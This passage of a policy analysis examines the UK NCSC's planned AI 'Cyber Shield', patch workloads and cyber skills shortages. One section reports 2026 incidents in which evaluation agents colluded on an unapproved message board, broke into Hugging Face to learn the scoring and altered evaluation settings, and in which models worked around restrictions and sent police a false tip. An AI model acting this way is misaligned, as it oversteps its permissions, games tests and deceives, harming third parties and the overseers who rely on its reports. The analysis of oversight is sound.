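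Press reports differ on who would be in charge during a national emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK *or* under the authority of individual organisations. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes national operations that stay under each organisation's control. The difference would matter if the NCSC wanted a water company to disconnect its pump controls during an attack and the company thought disconnecting them was more dangerous. The company could refuse if it kept control, as ITPro describes, but the government might be able to overrule it if the agents acted on behalf of the UK. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give a minister, rather than the NCSC or its agents, the power to order regulated organisations, including water companies,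 to take specific steps such as isolating high-risk systems when national security is threatened.

### The six functions

The July plan lists six functions the Shield would need. The NCSC admitted that some of them will need "significant progress in research".

National-level scanning is the most advanced part of the Shield, because the NCSC already scans British systems from the internet. The Shield would automate more of this scanning for critical networks and combine the results into a picture of the whole country's exposure. The NERV Centre, which the Treasury announced three months after the NCSC published the plan, has a very similar job, so it may end up doing this part of the Shield's work.

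National-level mitigation means limiting an attack across the country at once, for example by automatically blocking websites known to be malicious. This also exists in part. Since 2017 the NCSC's Protective DNS service has stopped computers in public bodies from reaching such sites. Doing this quickly for everyone would be harder, since one wrong entry on a national blocklist could cut millions of people off from the website of a legitimate bank or pharmacy.

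The third function, finding and mitigating vulnerabilities, is only partly built. The government's pilots and AISI's tests leave little doubt that AI can find serious flaws, but The Record reports that fully autonomous repair does not yet exist. To repair a flaw safely, an agent has to write a change that removes it, check that nothing else depends on the old behaviour, install the change without interrupting the service, and be able to undo it. A bad repair can stop a hospital's appointment system, which is more serious than the specialist's time wasted on a false report.

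Mitigation is easier than repair because an agent can often switch off a feature or block some traffic without changing the program. But Conventus Law reports that the NCSC advises working on the "challenges of automating mitigation steps", so the first version of the Shield will probably leave most changes to people.

Coordinated detection and response would let agents share information about an attack as it happens, so that information from one hospital can be used to protect others. Organisations already share warnings through the NCSC, but people usually read them and decide what to do. If agents acted on warnings directly, responses could take seconds instead of hours, but false alarms would spread just as fast.

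For that to work, the Shield needs federated agents, which cooperate despite having different owners. Each agent would have to prove who it is and whom it acts for, and the others would have to decide how much to trust it. An attacker who took over one trusted agent could use it to send false warnings that made other organisations shut down healthy systems. Secure identities would not prevent this, because the warnings would come from a genuine agent.

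The other functions depend on the last one, reliable and explainable AI. Futurescot describes it as AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time. An engineer needs to know why an agent closed a connection before deciding whether to reopen it. A language model's explanation of its action can be plausible and still omit the actual cause. A dependable record of each command and its effect may be more useful than the agent's explanation. The NCSC added an AI chapter to its list of research problems in October.

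### What the £60m buys

HM Treasury named two uses for the money, a £25m challenge fund and the scoping of a regulatory sandbox. It did not explain the other £35m. The July plan suggests much of this could pay for early trials. Computer Weekly's May report named five areas the Shield should protect: energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. Splitting the £35m equally would give each area £7m, with nothing for government networks. That could pay for trials at a few organisations in each area, but not for a permanent service for all of them.

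In a challenge fund, the government usually sets a problem and companies compete for money to solve it. The Treasury did not say which problems the companies will work on, how large the awards will be or when the fund will open. The £25m could pay for 25 projects at £1m each or 100 at £250,000. A small award may be enough to build a tool that sorts warnings, but hardly enough to prove that an agent can safely operate a power network. The fund is also small compared with other support for the industry. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a separate fund for British AI start-ups, announced in August.

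In April, Jarvis rejected ready-made products for critical infrastructure, but the NCSC wants to end up with "commercially-scalable solutions". The two aims are compatible if companies and network defenders first develop the tools together and then sell them more widely. In that case, the government will have to decide who owns the tools that public money helped to build and whether companies can sell them abroad.

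The sandbox is for companies that want to use agents on live systems but face rules written for people and ordinary software. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has run a similar scheme since 2016, letting companies test new services on a limited number of real customers under its supervision.

A sandbox for the Shield might let an electricity company give a blue agent control of some computers at one site for three months. The company and its regulator would agree beforehand which actions the agent could take, what it had to record, how engineers could stop it and who would pay if something failed. The regulator might then relax a rule or promise not to punish the company for an honest mistake within the agreed limits, but it could not excuse a crime. If a red agent moved from the company's network into a supplier's computers without permission, the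 Computer Misuse Act could still apply unless Parliament changed the law.

All of this is hypothetical, because the Treasury is paying only to scope the sandbox. Officials will work out whether Britain needs one, which rules it should cover and who should run it. Deciding who should run it may be especially difficult, because energy, water, health and finance have different regulators. For now, a company that lets an AI agent change a live system has to follow the existing rules and carries the existing risk.

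### Trust, mistakes and cost

Most of the specialists who commented on the July plan work for companies that sell security products, and their comments sometimes reflect what they sell. For instance, the head of a mobile security firm warned the NCSC not to neglect mobile devices (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*). But the specialists' doubts deserve attention, because the NCSC itself wrote that the Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that the government cannot build it alone.

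*NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) quoted Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ, who thought the biggest problem would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence in a way they trust and can use. The article also included the NCSC's answer, which is secure communication between agents that remain under each organisation's control. This deals with the technical side, but it does not give a bank a reason to report a break-in that might alarm its customers or attract its regulator's attention. Legal protection for organisations that share warnings in good faith would probably do more to encourage sharing.

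Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock asked whether autonomous repair would work as well in live critical infrastructure as in controlled tests. Even if 99.9% of the changes agents made were harmless, 10,000 changes a day across the country would still break something ten times a day. Shared tools make this worse, because a mistake in one approved agent could reach hundreds of organisations at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which didn't involve an AI agent, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

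In response, the NCSC plans to use agents in stages, first to identify weaknesses and later to repair them automatically, once system owners are confident enough to authorise it. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that is supposed to justify the Shield. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* accepts that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. A criminal whose agent crashes one target can move on to the next, while a water company has to keep the water running.

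Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio raised the question of cost, particularly for public bodies and infrastructure operators that may struggle to keep paying for AI. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's small test network cost $168, so a red agent that did the same once a week would cost about $8,700 a year. Real networks are usually larger, so testing them would cost more. The organisation would also have to connect the agents to its systems, employ people who can check their work and replace equipment too old for them to protect, which may cost more than the models. The NCSC wants to move from trials to commercial products, but it has not said who will pay for them.

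Several critics thought the NCSC should fix more basic weaknesses first. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, an AI and security company, pointed out that the NCSC, in its own post, blamed many successful attacks on outdated systems, late updates and weak access controls. He also cited the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found that nearly a third of government IT was old technology and that departments had no fully funded repair plans for half of the vulnerable systems. He told Lagonsin that an AI agent can't help with a system whose owners don't know they have it.

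Krell is right about unknown systems, but that partly supports the Shield, since scanning could help to find them. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse argued that many break-ins start with a process or configuration failure that an AI agent would not flag. However, models found a serious configuration error in AISI's test on its own research platform, which casts doubt on that claim. Agents are less likely to help where nobody will take responsibility for a repair. For example, Krell said that equipment linking office networks to industrial machinery often goes without updates because neither side's team thinks it owns the equipment.

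### When agents exceed their bounds

Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive told ITPro that the Shield could be a significant step forward, but not if it became "ungoverned AI without clear oversight". Two sets of incidents in 2026 made that warning more credible.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

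On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

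Neither case involved a defensive product in normal use. OpenAI's agents were looking for ways into computers because they were in a test of hacking ability. The Shield's designers would choose different goals and tighter limits, but its red agents would also look for ways in. The blue agents could do harm more easily than the agents in these incidents, because their owners would give them passwords and permission to change live systems. The Hugging Face case is especially relevant to the federated part of the design, in which large numbers of agents would communicate across organisations.

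When the NCSC published its plan on 7 July, it said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks that covered every stage of a break-in on real systems, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in that month, which started inside a leading developer's evaluation, arguably came close to being such an attack.

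These incidents suggest that instructions alone will not keep agents within their limits. Giving a water company's blue agent no account on the pump controls and no network connection to them would be safer than telling it to leave the pumps alone. Even that is not a guarantee, because two models took over AISI's hardest test network without login details. A separate system should therefore watch the agents and be able to cut them off, and staff should check its records often enough to catch a problem in minutes. Ministers have not made clear whether the new National Agentic Security Unit will also watch the government's own defensive agents.

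### How sovereign can the Shield be?

The NCSC calls the Shield a "sovereign" capability, which usually means that the country controls it, but the models that make it possible come mostly from American companies. CPO Magazine described Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family as typical of the models that would drive it, and said in July that the most capable version of Mythos was still in private testing. The companies therefore decide which British defenders can use their strongest models, and on what terms.

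Keast-Butler defined sovereignty more loosely in the Bletchley lecture. She said it "doesn’t have to mean 'made in the UK'", provided the country manages its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. She described it as a nation's ability to shape its own digital future while still using the best technology in the world. In October Narayan warned against relying "entirely" on foreign technology, which also leaves room for American models. By these definitions the Shield can run on foreign AI and still be sovereign, but only if Britain could manage if it lost any one supplier.

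The rest of the October package shows how much the government already depends on these companies. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times the Shield's entire budget. The Treasury presented the credits as a vote of confidence in British talent, but they also give the companies considerable influence over what the lab can do and can make it expensive to change supplier later. The Treasury did not announce a similar deal for the Shield. In April Jarvis welcomed OpenAI's decision to make Britain its first permanent home outside the United States, and Anthropic's plan to expand its British staff to 800. Having these companies in Britain makes their expertise easier to access, but they would still have to obey American law if Washington restricted access to their models.

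Handling classified intelligence is a further difficulty. Jarvis argued for a partnership partly because the government has such intelligence and companies don't. If an agent needs it to recognise a foreign attacker, the NCSC will have to keep the intelligence off the supplier's ordinary servers or run the model on government-controlled computers. If the model is closed, the supplier would have to agree to this. Britain could run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but AISI reports that these models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and the NCSC would have to consider who had trained them.

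That gap might matter less for defence than it seems. The government's first pilot found that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at finding flaws in code when given a good set-up. If this also holds for detecting and containing attacks, Britain could keep control of the permissions, the data and the links between agents, and treat the model as a replaceable part. Before it commits to a design, the NCSC could test this by cutting off the main supplier during an exercise and measuring how much of the Shield still works an hour later.

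## The AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester

The NERV Centre will need specialists to check its AI tools' findings, and the Cyber Shield will need others to supervise agents on live systems. The government plans to train some of these specialists in Manchester, at what Stan describes as a new NCSC centre for training government cyber and AI specialists. Little else is known about the centre.

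HM Treasury introduced the centre as "a new AI Centre of Excellence in Manchester to develop talent". The Treasury mentioned it alongside a chip design investment in Edinburgh and said the two would bring jobs and "new routes to training and skills". Its list of AI security measures includes the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield but not the Manchester centre, so ministers seem to have presented the centre mainly as a regional growth policy.

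It is not entirely clear who will get the training. New routes to training suggest newcomers, such as school leavers or career changers, but Stan's description could equally mean existing staff. Newcomers can fill empty posts, but they need years to gain experience. A short course for existing staff could be useful within weeks, but it would not increase the number of specialists in government.

Neither Stan nor EconoTimes reports an opening date, building, partners or number of training places for the centre, and it has no published budget of its own. The number of places matters because the government's scanning service covers 6,000 public bodies. A centre that trained 200 people a year would need 30 years to train one specialist for each body. At that size, it would mostly serve large departments and the NCSC, and the street-light council would still depend on advice from elsewhere.

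### Why Manchester

GCHQ has had an office in Manchester since 2019. Manchester News describes the city as a key base for the agency and as the second headquarters of both the science and technology department and the culture department. Both departments have had a role in cyber security policy. The NCSC was recruiting an AI specialist for Manchester in July 2026, three months before the Treasury's announcement.

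The government is also building a large office complex for staff from several departments on a former retail park in the Ancoats neighbourhood. Trendall calls it the Government Digital Campus, while Global Government Forum calls it the Manchester Digital Campus. On 26 February 2026 the government chose it as a base for the new Government Cyber Profession, which organises the careers of cyber specialists across departments. Global Government Forum reported that the campus would be the profession's primary hub, but Trendall quoted the government as calling the North West "a primary hub", so there could be others.

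The campus would be an obvious site for the training centre, but it was still under construction in March. GCHQ's existing office could probably take the first trainees sooner, but teaching hospital or council staff there would be difficult because few of them have high security clearance.

Politics may have played a part too. Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, was Mayor of Greater Manchester earlier in 2026, according to the University of Manchester's *Building a research-driven, innovation-led economy* (2026). But the government chose Manchester for the cyber profession before he took office, so his influence isn't needed to explain the location, though he may have welcomed it. Ministers had promoted the region even earlier. In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, a speech to the CYBERUK conference in Manchester, McFadden (2025) named the city and the North West among the places where he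 thought the cyber industry could grow.

### What the cyber profession already offers

In the British civil service, a "profession" connects people who do the same kind of work in different departments and sets standards and career paths for them. Global Government Forum counts 32 professions. The NCSC and the science and technology department were to run the cyber profession jointly. By early March, the government had not announced who would lead it. The government has since moved some cyber responsibilities between departments, so the NCSC's partner may have changed.

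The profession has four parts. A cyber resourcing hub will "streamline" recruitment, which could mean that a good candidate who narrowly misses a job in one department hears about a similar job in another. An academy will train staff, and an apprenticeship scheme will bring in new people. A common career framework will follow the professional standards of the UK Cyber Security Council, so a specialist's qualifications should mean the same thing in every department and to private employers.

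The academy and the Manchester centre look very similar, since both will train government cyber specialists and the NCSC has a role in both. The centre may be the academy's AI branch. If the two are separate, the government will have to decide which one teaches security analysts to use AI, and it could pay for the same course twice.

The centre would be most useful if it taught what departments found difficult in the government's first AI pilot, especially sorting the agents' results. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with the pilot teams, and a training centre could pass on that experience to departments that had no such help. Demand for this training could be very large if the NERV Centre searches code on a national scale.

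A course in Manchester could teach trainees which questions to ask when they carry out checks, but they would still need to know their own department's systems to answer them.

The centre will also have to keep updating what it teaches. AISI's tests showed how much the models can improve in four months, so a course built around one model's weaknesses could be out of date before its first students finish. Skills such as testing whether a flaw is real, limiting an agent's permissions and undoing a bad change should stay useful for longer.

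### Other Manchester institutions with similar names

In November 2026, GCHQ and three local universities launched the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART). The universities are Manchester, Salford and Manchester Metropolitan, and the national partners include the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI, according to Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*. The University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre* gives CHART's purpose as finding out how people and AI can work together, with benefits for the future of work and national security.

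Unlike the Manchester centre, which is for training, CHART does research. Its researchers may study questions that matter to the NCSC's trainees, such as when a person should trust an agent's warning. CHART was probably in preparation before the Treasury's announcement. In August, the University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026) advertised up to three government-supported fellowships on the same subject at the same three universities, initially until March 2028.

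The older North West Partnership for Security and Trust comes closer to training. It joins GCHQ with those three universities and Lancaster, and its work includes skills as well as research, according to N8 Research Partnership's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust*. When the University of Manchester joined, it explained that GCHQ had chosen the universities because they were near one another rather than because they shared a specialism. The partnership would be a natural source of teachers for the new centre.

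The University of Manchester is also an Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, a status with a similar name to the centre the Treasury announced. The NCSC awards it with a national research council, and 19 universities held it when Times Higher Education published *GCHQ forms first research partnership with UK universities*. Manchester received it in March 2024. According to Business Manchester's *University of Manchester recognised as Academic Centre of Excellence in cyber security* (2024), the criteria include a record of high-impact research and steady funding from several sources, so a university can hold the title without training civil servants.

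| Institution | Who is behind it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence | NCSC | training government specialists |
| Government Cyber Profession | NCSC and a government department | recruitment, training and careers |
| CHART | GCHQ and three universities | research on people working with AI |
| North West Partnership for Security and Trust | GCHQ and four universities | research, innovation and skills |
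| Academic Centre of Excellence status | NCSC and a research council | recognition of university research |

GCHQ or the NCSC is involved in all five, so some cooperation is likely. But neither Stan nor EconoTimes links the training centre to any of the universities, and the University of Manchester's summary of CHART does not mention training government staff.

### The shortage of specialists

The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that skills gaps were the biggest risk to the government's efforts to build cyber resilience. It found that one in three government cyber security roles was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023-24. Seventy per cent of the government's specialist security architects, who design systems to be hard for attackers to enter, were on temporary contracts.

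These figures predate the recent AI models, and the cyber profession may since have improved them, but they show two different problems. Vacant posts need new people, whom an academy or apprenticeship scheme could eventually supply. Contractors already have the skills, but departments often pay more for them and lose their knowledge when the contracts end, so the centre could help there only by preparing permanent staff to replace them.

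In January 2026 the Government Cyber Action Plan still said that demand for these skills was "growing faster than the supply of available talent". It attributed the shortage to pay and inconsistent career development, Global Government Forum reported. It also found that leaders did not understand cyber security well enough, so they gave it too little priority and money. Training specialists would not solve that problem, because a newly trained analyst who finds an urgent flaw may still have to persuade a director to take a public service offline.

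### What the NCSC pays

GCHQ's *NCSC AI Security Architect*, a job advertisement that closed on 16 July 2026, offered a starting salary of £55,758 in Manchester. The role involves researching how to build secure systems around AI, including AI agents and the controls on who or what can use a system. The Cyber Shield will need this expertise if agents from different organisations are to recognise and trust one another.

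A strong candidate could earn more than the starting salary. GCHQ adds a skills payment of £15,757 for those who meet its criteria, which brings the total to £71,515. Reaching the next skill level raises the payment to £33,448 and the total to £89,206. Employees also receive a Civil Service pension, paid for life. Under the current scheme, each year worked at the starting salary adds roughly £1,200 to the annual pension.

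A private employer would therefore have to offer more than £71,515 to beat the cash pay of a new recruit who qualifies for the first skills payment, and considerably more to make up for the pension. Some firms in the North West may not go that high, but the leading AI developers probably can, and they want people with the same skills. The NCSC is most likely to lose its best AI specialists to these developers, even if its pay looks reasonable compared with an ordinary company's.

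The job has other drawbacks. Applicants must be British citizens, live within commuting distance and pass Developed Vetting, the highest level of security clearance. GCHQ doesn't pay relocation costs. It warns that an application may take six to nine months, so somebody who applied on the closing date might not start until some time between January and April 2027. By then the AI models the new architect has to secure may be two generations newer. The delay is a reason to train people who already have clearance, because they can use what they learn at once.

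The advertisement covers only one job, and departments set their own pay. A council or hospital may offer much less and have no skills payment to add. Trendall reported that the cyber profession would introduce "a competitive total employee offer", but this could mean either higher pay or presenting the pension, holidays and flexible hours more attractively.

### Does training help if people leave?

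Suppose the centre trains 100 specialists a year for government, and a quarter of those still there leave each year. Their number will grow until it levels off at 400, when 100 people leave for every 100 who arrive. If only a tenth leave each year, it will level off at 1,000. To reach 1,000 with the higher leaving rate, the centre would have to train 250 people a year, so keeping people can increase the number in government as much as making the centre two and a half times larger.

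Training may itself lead more analysts to leave government departments, especially if their salaries stay the same. Knowing how to check an AI agent's findings is as useful to a bank as to a department, and a certificate from the NCSC would make it easy for analysts to prove they have that skill.

GCHQ's skills payments offer one answer, because they link pay to training. An architect who moves from the first payment to the second earns £17,691 more, a rise of about a quarter. If the Manchester centre's courses led to similar payments in other departments, trainees would have a reason to finish the course and to stay. On top of the cost of the courses, giving 400 people the lower payment would add £6.3m a year to the pay bill, before tax and pensions.

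The government could also require trainees to stay for two or three years or repay part of the cost of their training. Many employers do this, but it mostly delays departures, and a rich company can cover the repayment for someone it wants to hire. Interesting work may do more to keep people. The NCSC can offer access to intelligence and responsibility for defending the whole country, which no private employer can match, but a small department with old systems can't offer that.

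Some of those who leave will still be useful to Britain. A specialist who moves from a department to a water company continues to protect critical national infrastructure, and the company may need them more. The government has paid for the training either way, but it could better claim to have improved national security if it tracked where the centre's trainees went.

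## What the cases share and where they differ: finding flaws and fixing them

Wherever the government's trained specialists work, they will spend part of their time finding flaws and part of it getting other people to fix them. Which task was slower varied across the cases so far. AISI's tests don't help with this comparison, because nobody had to repair the simulated networks afterwards.

| Case | Who finds the flaw | Who must fix it | How fast | Who pays |
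|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | private researchers using AI | PHP's maintainers, then every server owner | 81 days to a patch, then anything from hours to never | OpenAI for the audit, owners for the updates |
| AI pilots on government code | departments' own teams using AI | the same departments | not published | the government |
| Vulnerability Monitoring Service | a central scanner | each of 6,000 public bodies | about eight days for DNS weaknesses | central government for the scan, each body for the repair |
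| AI-assisted attacks reported in November | attackers, who used known flaws | owners who had not yet done so | not before the attack | the victims |

With PHP, discovery limited progress more than repair did until Calif used AI to prove that the old bug was dangerous. After that, repair was the limit, first for the maintainers and then for every server owner.

The government pilots got stuck between finding flaws and fixing them, when people had to sort the AI's findings. The fixing was probably easier than with PHP, because a department that corrects its own code usually has only one running service to update. That makes the government's own code a good place to use AI to find flaws, but a poor guide to how the NERV Centre would manage with products that thousands of organisations run.

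The scanning service's remaining eight days are probably spent mostly on repair, since the scanner works continuously. In the November attacks, repair was clearly the bottleneck, because none of the weaknesses were new. Repair seems to matter more the further the finder of a flaw is from the people who have to fix it, although four cases can show only a rough pattern.

### What happens if AI finds ten times as many flaws

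A simple formula connects discovery with repair:

open flaws = flaws found per day × average days to fix

Open flaws are those that have been found but not yet fixed. Their average number over the long run is the number found per day multiplied by the average number of days each takes to fix, provided that staff fix flaws as fast as new ones arrive. Suppose scanners across the country find 100 flaws a day. If each takes 60 days to fix, roughly the "nearly two months" the government gave for its scanning service's starting point, 6,000 flaws are open at any time. Cutting the average to eight days, as the service did, lowers the number to 800.

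If AI then finds 1,000 flaws a day and each still takes eight days to fix, 8,000 will be open at any time, a third more than before repairs got faster. To get back to 800, staff would have to fix the average flaw in about 19 hours.

Keeping to eight days would be difficult because staff would have to make ten times as many repairs every day. If they can make only 120 a day, they can keep up with 100 new flaws a day, but with 1,000 the backlog grows by 880 a day and reaches 26,400 after 30 days.

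But all of these flaws were in the software before anyone found them. Suppose the country's systems contain 100,000 flaws that nobody knows about. If staff find 100 a day and take eight days to repair each one, after 30 days they have fixed 2,200 and 97,800 remain. If they find 1,000 a day and repair each one just as quickly, they have fixed 22,000 and 78,000 remain. The list of known flaws awaiting repair is ten times as long in the second case, but the country is safer because fewer flaws remain in total.

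If staff can make only 120 repairs a day, they will make 3,600 in 30 days with the faster search, not many more than the 2,200. They can still benefit if they sort the 30,000 flaws well enough to repair the 3,600 most dangerous.

Finding a flaw therefore helps if defenders act before attackers do. They are most likely to manage this with code that only they run. With a product like PHP, owners who install the patch late may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

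Average fix times can also hide a group of flaws that stay open for years. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reported data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their open flaws rated critical or high were at least 90 days old. Firms could still be fixing most flaws quickly. If a firm fixed nine flaws in ten within five days and took 1,000 days over the tenth, about 87% of its open flaws would be at least 90 days old at any time. Speeding up the nine quick repairs would barely reduce the number of open flaws.

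### The patch wave

The NCSC expects the number of flaws found to rise sharply. In May its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations of every size to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old weaknesses. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes these weaknesses to technical debt, which builds up when organisations put short-term gains before resilient products. Both software makers and their customers have this debt. The street-light company took some on when it released its page without a proper security check, and a council takes on more each year it keeps an unsupported server to save money.

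Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open-source programs and online services. He attributed the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Calif's experience with PHP fits that description. Such skill and knowledge may matter less now, since the attackers the NCSC described in November were often getting results with cheap open models and known weaknesses.

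Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* gives an early example of the increase. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by the previous version of Claude. That is about twelve times as many, so a tenfold rise is plausible for at least some products. But Mozilla can put all the fixes into one update, and most copies of Firefox install updates automatically. The wave of patches will be hardest on organisations that run many different products and have to test each update by hand.

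Whitehouse advised organisations to start with the systems that outsiders can reach and work inwards, through rented cloud services to the machines in their own buildings. They should turn on automatic updates where the supplier offers them, preferably hot patching, which doesn't interrupt the service. Where they can't, they should plan for more frequent updates and accept some disruption. The NCSC suggested that organisations decide what comes first using a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, which is based on factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and how much harm they could do with it.

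How long to test an update before installing it depends on the system. A public website and a machine that controls medical equipment need different testing times, so a single national deadline for patches would probably harm some systems.

The agency also asked software makers to use memory safety and containment. Memory-safe programming languages prevent a common type of error in how programs store data. Containment limits what an attacker can reach after a break-in. Both reduce the number of urgent repairs, but rewriting old software takes years.

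### Old systems that nobody can patch

Some flaws never get a patch. If one of the 100 flaws found each day is in a system that nobody can repair, the list grows by 365 a year however quickly staff deal with the other 99. Whitehouse advised bringing such systems back into support or replacing them.

The government has many old systems and doesn't know how vulnerable they are. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, published in January 2025, counted at least 228 of them. It also reported significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems that independent assessors examined in 2024. According to Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO*, 63 of the 228 had a red rating, which means that serious problems were likely and would be damaging. Some old systems can still be patched, but the red-rated ones are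 the most likely to need replacing.

Money is a large part of the problem, since about half of the 228 had no fully funded repair plan in March 2024. The 2021 Spending Review gave departments £1.3bn for cyber security and old technology, but from 2023 some of them cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities, according to a passage in the same British audit quoted by NIK, Poland's state audit office. The government estimated that it had spent nearly half of its £4.7bn IT budget in 2019 on keeping old systems running. That is more than fifteen times the £130m announced in October, and most of it did not improve security.

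The government's January 2026 cyber plan aims first to make an inventory of old systems and their weaknesses, rather than replace them all at once, The Record reported. MacColl, an analyst quoted there, called funding "the big unsaid part" and thought there was too little of it to replace old infrastructure. The NERV Centre could make the inventory more complete, but a department will gain little from knowing more about a system's flaws if it can't afford to replace the system.

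Industrial equipment can be worse. In *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that hundreds of controllers at American waterworks were open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising, and attackers were already exploiting such equipment. The 42% figure is a warning for Britain, although the share here may be lower because British waterworks may be in better condition.

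The American case also shows that finding an exposed controller can help even when its flaw can't be fixed, because a utility that learns its controller is online can disconnect it the same afternoon. The NERV Centre's work on exposure could therefore help water companies more than its search for new flaws, provided it can work out which company owns each controller.

### Are the owners ready?

In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience and expected AI to uncover and exploit long-standing weaknesses. The NCSC has a reason to sound alarming, because it wants organisations to spend more on security, but other evidence supports the forecast. AI-assisted attacks are already increasing, and models that criminals can run without safeguards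 may match GPT-6.2 Astra in the coming year. Such attacks are less certain to stop power or water supplies, because that usually requires knowledge of the particular equipment as well as a way into the network.

Two years is a short time for the owners of old systems. In TechTarget on 25 November, Galbraith wrote that the £130m programmes had a readiness problem, because their success would depend on execution as well as technology. The cases show some of what execution involves. An organisation can act on a warning only if it knows that it owns the system, has somebody who can judge and install the fix, and can interrupt the service while that person works. The street-light council may lack all of these. If so, better AI at the NCSC would lead the council to receive more warnings and ignore more of them.

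A House of Lords committee on national resilience heard similar evidence. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, told it that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience", according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). His assessment carries weight because his unit ran the AI pilots and has little reason to exaggerate the public sector's weakness. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans were inadequate for the severity of the threat.

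There is a case for spending on finding flaws before everyone is ready to fix them. Departments fixed every critical flaw the pilots found, so at least some system owners can act on a clear warning. Directors may also not fund a repair until someone shows them that an outsider could break in. The Budget's £24m for public services could help pay for repairs, though it won't replace many old systems.

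The government has also been slow to decide who should do what. Its National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the wider economy, was first due by the end of 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that officials now hoped to publish it on 9 December, and that the most important details would be in its timetable for implementing the measures. Baroness Northover, a member of the Lords committee, called the plan's continued absence "serious". If the timetable includes dates and money for repairs, it will partly address Galbraith's criticism.

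### Who pays for a flaw

The Society for Computers and Law's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites government research that put the average cost of a significant cyber attack at over £190,000 and the total cost at about £14.7bn a year. It also cites an estimate from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add more than £30bn to government borrowing.

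Even so, an organisation can have good financial reasons to leave a flaw alone. Suppose a council would have to pay £10,000 to replace its old server, and there is a 2% chance that the street-light flaw leads to an attack costing £190,000. Its expected loss is £3,800, so it saves money by waiting. Across all 301 councils, though, the expected loss is more than £1.1m. The software company could prevent most of that loss with one patch, but it bears little of the loss itself unless its contracts make it responsible.

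This is the main economic argument for making software companies liable. The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs* reported that in November 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee warned of "a huge increase in the private ownership of public risk". The MPs meant that private companies increasingly control risks that could harm everyone, and they wanted developers to be liable for avoidable vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity* adds that companies assess themselves against the current voluntary code. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in 2027, will let regulators fine companies and order them to recall insecure products.

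Liability would be hard to apply to PHP. Its maintainers give the software away and could never pay for damage to millions of websites. If they were liable, they might stop, and users would lose the people who write the patches. A British law would also have to define "avoidable". The street-light company's missing check was clearly avoidable, but many skilled reviewers had missed the PHP bug. In 2027 an AI model may take a few hours to find a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found in 2024, so the standard would have to change as the tools improve.

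Owners will pay for most repairs, and they and their customers will pay for most of the damage, until the government has held next year's consultation and decided who should be liable.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

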